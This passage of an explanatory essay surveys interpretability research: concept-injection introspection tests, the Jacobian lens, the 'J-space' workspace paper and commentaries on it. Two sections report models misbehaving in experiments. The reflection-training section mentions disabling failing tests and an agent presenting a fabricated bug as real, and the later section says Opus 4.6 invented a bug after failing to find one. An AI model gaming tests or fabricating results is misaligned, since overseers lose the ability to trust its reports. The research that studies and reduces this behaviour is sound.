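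With no added explanation, injection at layers 21 to 42 of 64 raised the final probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But the logit lens showed the probability starting to rise around layer 48 and approaching 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropping sharply in the last two or three layers.

The delay suggests that the model needs several layers to turn the trace into an answer. Hahami and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 8B, where the location of an altered sentence emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20. The late drop could come from gates like Gemma's, but Kulveit and his coauthors didn't test this. The drop could also be partly an artifact of the logit lens, which can mislead at intermediate layers.

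This probability rose to 39.9% when the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how transformers can access their earlier states. Results with other prompts make it doubtful that the model used the explanation to examine itself. Accuracy in this table is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%.

| What the prompt said about the intervention | Added text | Accuracy |
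|---|---|---|
| A concept was injected into activations (true) | none | 50% |
| A concept was injected into activations (true) | accurate document | 70% |
| The model's weights were fine-tuned (false) | accurate document | 84% |
| Something made a concept "more salient" | meaningless Latin filler | 84% |

A false description worked better than the true one, and meaningless filler could work as well as an explanation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because the model then said "yes" in 97% of trials without an injection. The prompt seems to affect how readily a model reports a signal at least as much as it affects whether the model has one.

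### Measuring a report in bits

The experimenters also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, and measured the result in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose an experimenter injects "cats", "dogs", "bread" or "cheese" equally often. Identifying the concept takes two yes/no questions, so perfect reports carry 2 bits each. If a model can distinguish animals from foods but guesses within each pair, its reports carry 1 bit each. If it always says "bread", it is right a quarter of the time, but its reports carry no information.

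With nine concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The rise from 0.61 to 1.05 bits with the accurate document is equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts to about four instead of about six. Both measurements come from a logit-lens reading at layer 62, not from the model's final answers. Accuracy also varied widely between concepts. With the document, the reading was right for 99.7% of injections of "programming" but only 0.2% of injections of "bread".

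The model had to answer with a number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to say the planted word could not produce the right answer. But if the planted representation persisted, later layers could match it to the list without representing it as a thought. The highest figure across all prompts was 1.66 bits, from a prompt with which the model detected injections at chance level.

### A route, an alarm or a description

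These experiments establish a causal route from an altered internal state to a report. They also show that the mechanism responds to more than the length of an activation. In Gemma, the length of a concept vector correlates only weakly with detection (−0.15). In Qwen, random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

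The circuit in Gemma still looks like an anomaly detector with many sensors and a shared switch. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's four conditions. Singh and colleagues require a state that represents another state, and none of the components found so far is a convincing example. The geology features represent geology, and the gates make "no" more likely in ordinary text too, so the gates more plausibly represent something about the answer than about the model.

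A better candidate comes from layer 45, where Macar and colleagues computed the difference between Gemma's activations for concepts it often detected and those it rarely detected. Steering with this difference made Gemma's ordinary replies sound more surprised, while steering with the corresponding difference at the injection layer did not. The layer 45 activations may therefore carry a signal of novelty. But that signal could represent surprise without representing that Gemma's own processing is abnormal.

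The circuit also doesn't rule out that injections merely disrupt a trained denial, since that explanation also predicts a default "no" that an injection suppresses. Asking Gemma the reverse question, whether its processing is free of injected thoughts, could test this. If the injection only weakens "no", Gemma should wrongly answer "yes". If Gemma uses the signal as information about its state, it should answer "no".

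Singh and colleagues found that the same Gemma model often mistook the obsession prompts for injections, so researchers could also test whether these prompts activate the same carriers and suppress the same gates. If they do, the circuit responds to unusual states in general, though that alone would not exclude a second-order representation.

### Looking for a separate second-order state

Suppose a model has one state that represents bread and another with the content "a state of mine represents bread". If the two are separate, experimenters should be able to edit either one alone:

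| Edit after planting "bread" | What the model writes about | What it reports thinking about |
|---|---|---|
| None | bread | bread |
| Remove the second state | bread | nothing unusual |
| Remove the bread state but keep the second | its original topic | bread, wrongly |
| Change "bread" to "ocean" in the second state | bread | ocean, wrongly |

If the report comes directly from the bread state, removing that state should also remove the report. The last edit would also test whether the second state has a replaceable part, as a symbol would.

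An edit near the output could produce some of these results just by changing the answer's words, so the experiment would need to test several kinds of response, such as choosing from a numbered list, expressing less confidence and correcting an earlier sentence. The edit should affect all of these when they concern the model's state, but not answers about whether a passage mentions bread or what another model is thinking. Singh and colleagues treat this kind of separability as a practical sign of second-order representation, not as part of its definition, so a failure to separate the states would not rule it out.

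Finding the second state with a probe would not be enough. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) illustrates why, using small artificial agents that send each other messages, some of which get corrupted. One probe read the actual message from the sender's internal state with 74.7% accuracy, and another read whether the message had been corrupted. But a corrupted message differs from the intended one, so the second probe might have computed corruption from two first-order states, the intended message and the actual one. The experimenters removed the directions that the first probe used and trained new probes on what remained. This still didn't show that the agent represented corruption separately, because information about the message could survive in other directions.

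What a circuit represents may also depend on why training produced it. Lindsey points out that models never encountered concept injection during training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. On accounts such as Shea's, that purpose helps determine what the mechanism's states are about. If training kept Gemma's gates because they helped the model reject false claims, their content probably concerns the answer. The case that they describe the model would be stronger if training kept them because they responded to the model's own errors. Researchers could look for evidence in ordinary conversations, without injection, where the carriers become active and the gates' activity falls.

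## The word-linked states a model can report and reason with

In experiments with planted concepts, researchers put a state into a model and test whether it reaches the model's answer. In work published in July 2026, a team at Anthropic instead looked for internal states that generally make a model more likely to say particular words, then tested what else the model does with those states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that the model uses a small set of such states for reports, silent reasoning and following instructions about what to think about. Most of its other processing does not depend on them.

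### From a small nudge to a list of words

The team's method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small change to an activation **h** at one layer and position. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activation at that position and later ones. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe the relationship. Each entry shows how much one number in the final activation changes per unit change in one number in **h**.

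A single Jacobian describes a single text. The Anthropic team computed Jacobians for a thousand passages of 128 tokens and averaged them over the passages, the positions of the change, and the current and later positions where it had effects. This gives one matrix *J* for each layer. The lens multiplies an activation by *J* and then applies the model's own output stage:

lens(**h**) = softmax(*U* norm(*J***h**))

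Here *U* is the unembedding, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually read only the top few.

The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves the activation unchanged, so it gave the wrong scores for the toy model's early layer, which kept its two entries in the opposite order. Changing the first entry in that layer changes the second entry of the final activation, and vice versa, so *J* swaps them. For English text about cats, *J* turns the activation (0, 3) into (3, 0), and the scores become 3 for "the" and 0 for "le".

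Averaging the Jacobian across texts separates what a model could say from what it is about to say. Suppose a state stands for spiders, and strengthening it raises the score for "spider" by 1 in each of ten texts, at the current or a later position. In one of those texts, which asks about legs, it also raises the score for "eight" by 3. The Jacobian for that text would link the state mainly to "eight". Averaged over all ten texts, the effects are 1 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so the state is linked mainly to "spider", the word it tends to make available across contexts.

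An older method, the tuned lens, fits a matrix that predicts the model's final output from an intermediate activation, and it often skips the steps in between. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in one of three commentaries invited by Anthropic and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A fitted prediction includes whatever later layers usually compute from the activation. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

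*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares two of the lenses on the small open model Gemma 3 4B. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about what "the animal that spins webs" has. The Jacobian lens gives "spiders" as the top word at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26.

### A sparse set of directions

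The lens gives one direction per vocabulary token at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions can reproduce any activation. To pick out something narrower, the Anthropic team allow only a few directions at a time, and only in positive amounts:

**h** ≈ a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + … + aₖ**v**ₖ, with every a ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

The J-space is the set of all points that such sums can reach. Suppose that activations have two entries, the directions are "cat" (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "pet" (1, 1), and k is 1. The activation (2, 2) is in the J-space because it is twice "pet". The activation (3, 1) is outside the J-space, so its J-space component is the nearest point inside, (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1).

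The team chose 25 directions because, in the middle layers, that was typically around the point where the next direction improved the reconstruction less than a random one would. These directions explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information.

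The readings make sense only in part of the network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, they are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, they switch to showing the next word of the output.

### Reporting a thought and holding one in mind

The lens finds states that influence words, so it is unsurprising that these states influence reports. Whether other states could also influence reports is a more informative question. The Anthropic team took ordinary concept vectors, made the same way as Lindsey's "bread" vector, and split each into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component contained only 6–7% of the variance.

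They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another item, such as soccer with rugby. When they swapped only the J-space components, scaled to the same size as the other edits, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vectors. The smaller effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

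They found a similar division with planted concepts. They wrote a reply in which the model claimed to detect a thought and had only to name it. Without an injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", a default guess like Qwen's "apple". When they injected the direction for "lightning" during the user's question, the model named lightning at that point in the reply but not earlier. This is evidence only about how a model names a planted concept, since the experimenters wrote the claim to have noticed it.

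The model can also hold a concept in the J-space while doing an unrelated task. Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. It copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, it again copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven".

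It is less clear how much of this is control. Merely mentioning a concept put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly helped keep it out, though calling the concept irrelevant worked better.

Another experiment gives better evidence that instructions can change the J-space selectively. The experimenters told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but the output of a probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely changed. The model seems to have added the label without changing how it represented the code itself.

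### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal without naming it. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The Anthropic team measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

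Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, swaps of this kind produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. If the swaps worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

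In longer calculations such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 shows the result of each step in order (21, 42, 49). In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the most likely answer (63 × 2 + 7), while replacing 42 with the same number gave 70 (63 + 7). But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

That fits the case in which Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, though it had used a different one. Some arithmetic steps leave intermediate results that the model can report, while others may leave nothing reportable. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who wrote another of the invited commentaries, compare this with people's mistaken accounts of their own thinking, but say the parallel still needs more evidence.

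### What continues without the J-space

Swapping Spanish for French changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about a passage but not its ability to continue it. Without the swap, the lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in both kinds of task. The state was therefore present in both, but the model used it only to answer questions about the passage.

In another experiment, line length entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or reason with it. A model has to keep track of line length to break lines at the right width. But when Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a passage, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered F, or S after the swap. The pattern held across eleven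 passages.

The Anthropic team also removed the ten most active directions at every position, across a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage nearly as well as before. It became much worse at translating, summarizing and writing sonnets, falling below an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math problems dropped less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

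The team describe the tasks a model can still do without the J-space as automatic and the others as flexible. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as independent of the J-space. It would then be true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The distinction would explain more if it predicted which tasks need the J-space, but the team say they can't yet predict this for an arbitrary task.

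### Training a reflection that nobody requests

If a model reasons with states that it could put into words, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks. The Anthropic team tested this with counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took ten thousand unfinished tasks from Haiku 4.5 and stopped each at a random turn. In some, the model had already done something wrong, such as disabling a failing test.
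2. They added a question inviting reflection, such as what the most honest next step would be.
3. Haiku wrote a reflection with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained Haiku to produce the reflection, without training it on any other part of the task.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, an agent had planted a software bug and had to summarize its progress. The summaries were scored for dishonesty on a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), and the average fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive users, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

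After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens before the model answered. Removing 176 directions linked to such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. On the deception test, removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score only to 0.23 and also made the original model worse, so the explanation is less complete for that test.

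These results support the claim that reports and silent reasoning share states, because training on one changed the other and removing the word-linked directions reversed much of the change. Nanda considers the results weak evidence for the lens specifically, because other theories of how models work could also have suggested the method. Training on ten thousand ethical reflections might make a model more ethical in general. Attaching the same reflections to unrelated tasks would help show whether the link to each situation matters.

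The experiment also makes accurate self-reports harder to interpret. If a model says that it values honesty and then behaves honestly, training it to say so may have made it honest, and the model may not have discovered anything about itself.

### The comparison with a global workspace

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed for the brain. According to the theory, many specialized processes run separately, and a shared workspace with limited capacity makes selected information available to all of them. People can report what enters the workspace, but not most of what happens outside it. The Anthropic team compare only these functions and take no position on whether models have experiences.

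Some of their evidence that these states are broadly available comes from the model's weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. The team also identified the 1% of attention heads that best copy these directions between positions. With those heads switched off, the model named a planted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off randomly chosen heads caused no drop.

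The J-space's capacity is harder to measure because many active directions can belong to one idea. After reading only "shark" in a list, Sonnet 4.5 had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" among its top lens words. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, distinguish three claims in their commentary. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace in the traditional sense, connecting separate modules. Butlin and colleagues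 find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. They don't object to the term "global workspace", but they note that the study doesn't show that models have separate modules.

They also point out that the lens selects directions for their effects on later outputs. It is therefore less surprising than it seems that many later components respond to these directions, and each direction could influence outputs by a different route. This objection doesn't apply as easily to the Spanish experiment, where the same direction affected some tasks and not others.

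Nanda and two junior researchers tried to replicate the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, and he considers the core claims confirmed, though the detailed results were mixed. Swapping directions had a weak but positive effect on reports, and telling the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The multilingual results replicated, but those on planning rhymes and on arithmetic did not, perhaps because of experimental error or because the model is weaker. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. Until someone tests harder questions, the best evidence that these states carry intermediate steps comes from Anthropic's own models.

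### Words in the lens and symbols in the model

Reuse has the most direct support of the criteria for symbols. A single swap of France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps at ordinary strength succeeded on only 76 of 192 trials, and swaps at double strength on 101. At ordinary strength, country swaps succeeded on 42 of 48 trials and number swaps on none. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number words.

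There is also evidence that activity is nearly all-or-none. The Anthropic team replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other as the blend changed. Even with the most ambiguous blends, the activation for most sentences ended up close to one country or the other. This is much like the test with the days of the week, and the measurement didn't use the lens. But activity outside the J-space also became sharply divided, though somewhat later, so this discreteness isn't unique to word-linked states.

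Dehaene and Naccache note another sign, which is that most words at a given position have unremarkable scores in the lens and a few have extreme ones. They call such activity "spiky" and say we should expect it from a continuous system that emulates discrete symbols. They think human conscious thought works this way, with neurons that vary continuously but act together like symbols in a language of thought.

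The spikes could also come partly from the lens itself. It has one direction for each token, so any state close to a few of those directions will produce a few high scores. The definition of the J-space likewise allows only a few directions at once. Early layers show no spikes, so the method doesn't produce them everywhere. But a spiky reading shows only that few words are active, and each could still vary in strength rather than being either on or off. "Spanish", for example, could be active to different degrees, and later layers could respond differently to each.

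The limit to single words certainly comes from the lens, which can show "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". To get around this, the team built a direction for each of about 12,700 common words from the model's average activation just before it would say the word. Using these directions to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. The model's own units are therefore not limited to tokens. Butlin and colleagues suggest that these units might include one state for "dog" in place of the separate directions for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", and perhaps different states for a dog that acts and a dog that something acts on.

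That last possibility concerns binding, and the lens reveals very little about it. A list containing "cats", "dogs" and "chase" doesn't show who is chasing whom. The arithmetic swaps show that the model treats a sum differently from a product, but this might depend on the layer at which each number becomes active rather than on a role stored with the number. The Anthropic team acknowledge that the J-space may have structure that a list of words can't show. Researchers could look for this structure by fitting the tensor product formula to the J-space component alone and testing the fit on withheld pairs of words and roles.

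### Traces of the assistant's own conduct

Most words the lens shows relate to something in the task, such as a spider, a language or a sum, but some seem to describe what the model is doing. When Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on citrus fruits, "thinking" and "imagery" appeared as well as "orange". When Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one, "panic" and then "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception.

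The Anthropic team looked for such signs systematically by comparing Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. When Sonnet 4.5 played another character, the lens often showed "fictional" or "disclaimer" at the start of its turn. When the experimenters wrote a reply in which Sonnet 4.5 chose an option it had previously rejected, the lens showed "BUT", though the model still defended the option in 88% of cases. The base model showed these signs rarely or much more weakly, so later training seems to have made the assistant's point of view more prominent.

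These signs could be first-order states about what the assistant says and prefers, rather than about the model's internal states. A role-play is visible in the text, and "BUT" could come from comparing the written choice with the one the assistant would make.

Reports of experience don't settle the matter either. Removing J-space directions made the model's accounts of its stream of consciousness more detached and mechanical, but it did the same to descriptions of what a person feels when opening a letter from someone long out of touch, so the directions support writing about experience in general.

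Nanda and his colleagues found a different kind of candidate in Qwen. Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared when a text was ambiguous, for example after a line that might belong to a poem. Steering against them made the model miss puns such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Nanda tentatively interprets the tokens as a sign that the model had started a procedure for resolving the ambiguity. They might instead represent a fact about the sentence, that it is unclear.

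In one case, the model's state was not visible in its text. The Anthropic team told models to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The models copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept almost always appeared in the lens. In Sonnet 4.5, words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

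Dehaene and Naccache count this as an early sign of self-monitoring. The Anthropic team tentatively call it a trace of metacognition and acknowledge they haven't shown that the failure causes the words. Suppression almost always failed, so there were few successful trials for comparison. The instruction itself might prompt "damn", because people who write about trying not to think of something usually write about failing.

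To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters could leave the instruction in place but remove the bridge from the J-space while the model copies the sentence. "Damn" should then disappear if it registers a failure, but remain if it is only a response to the instruction.
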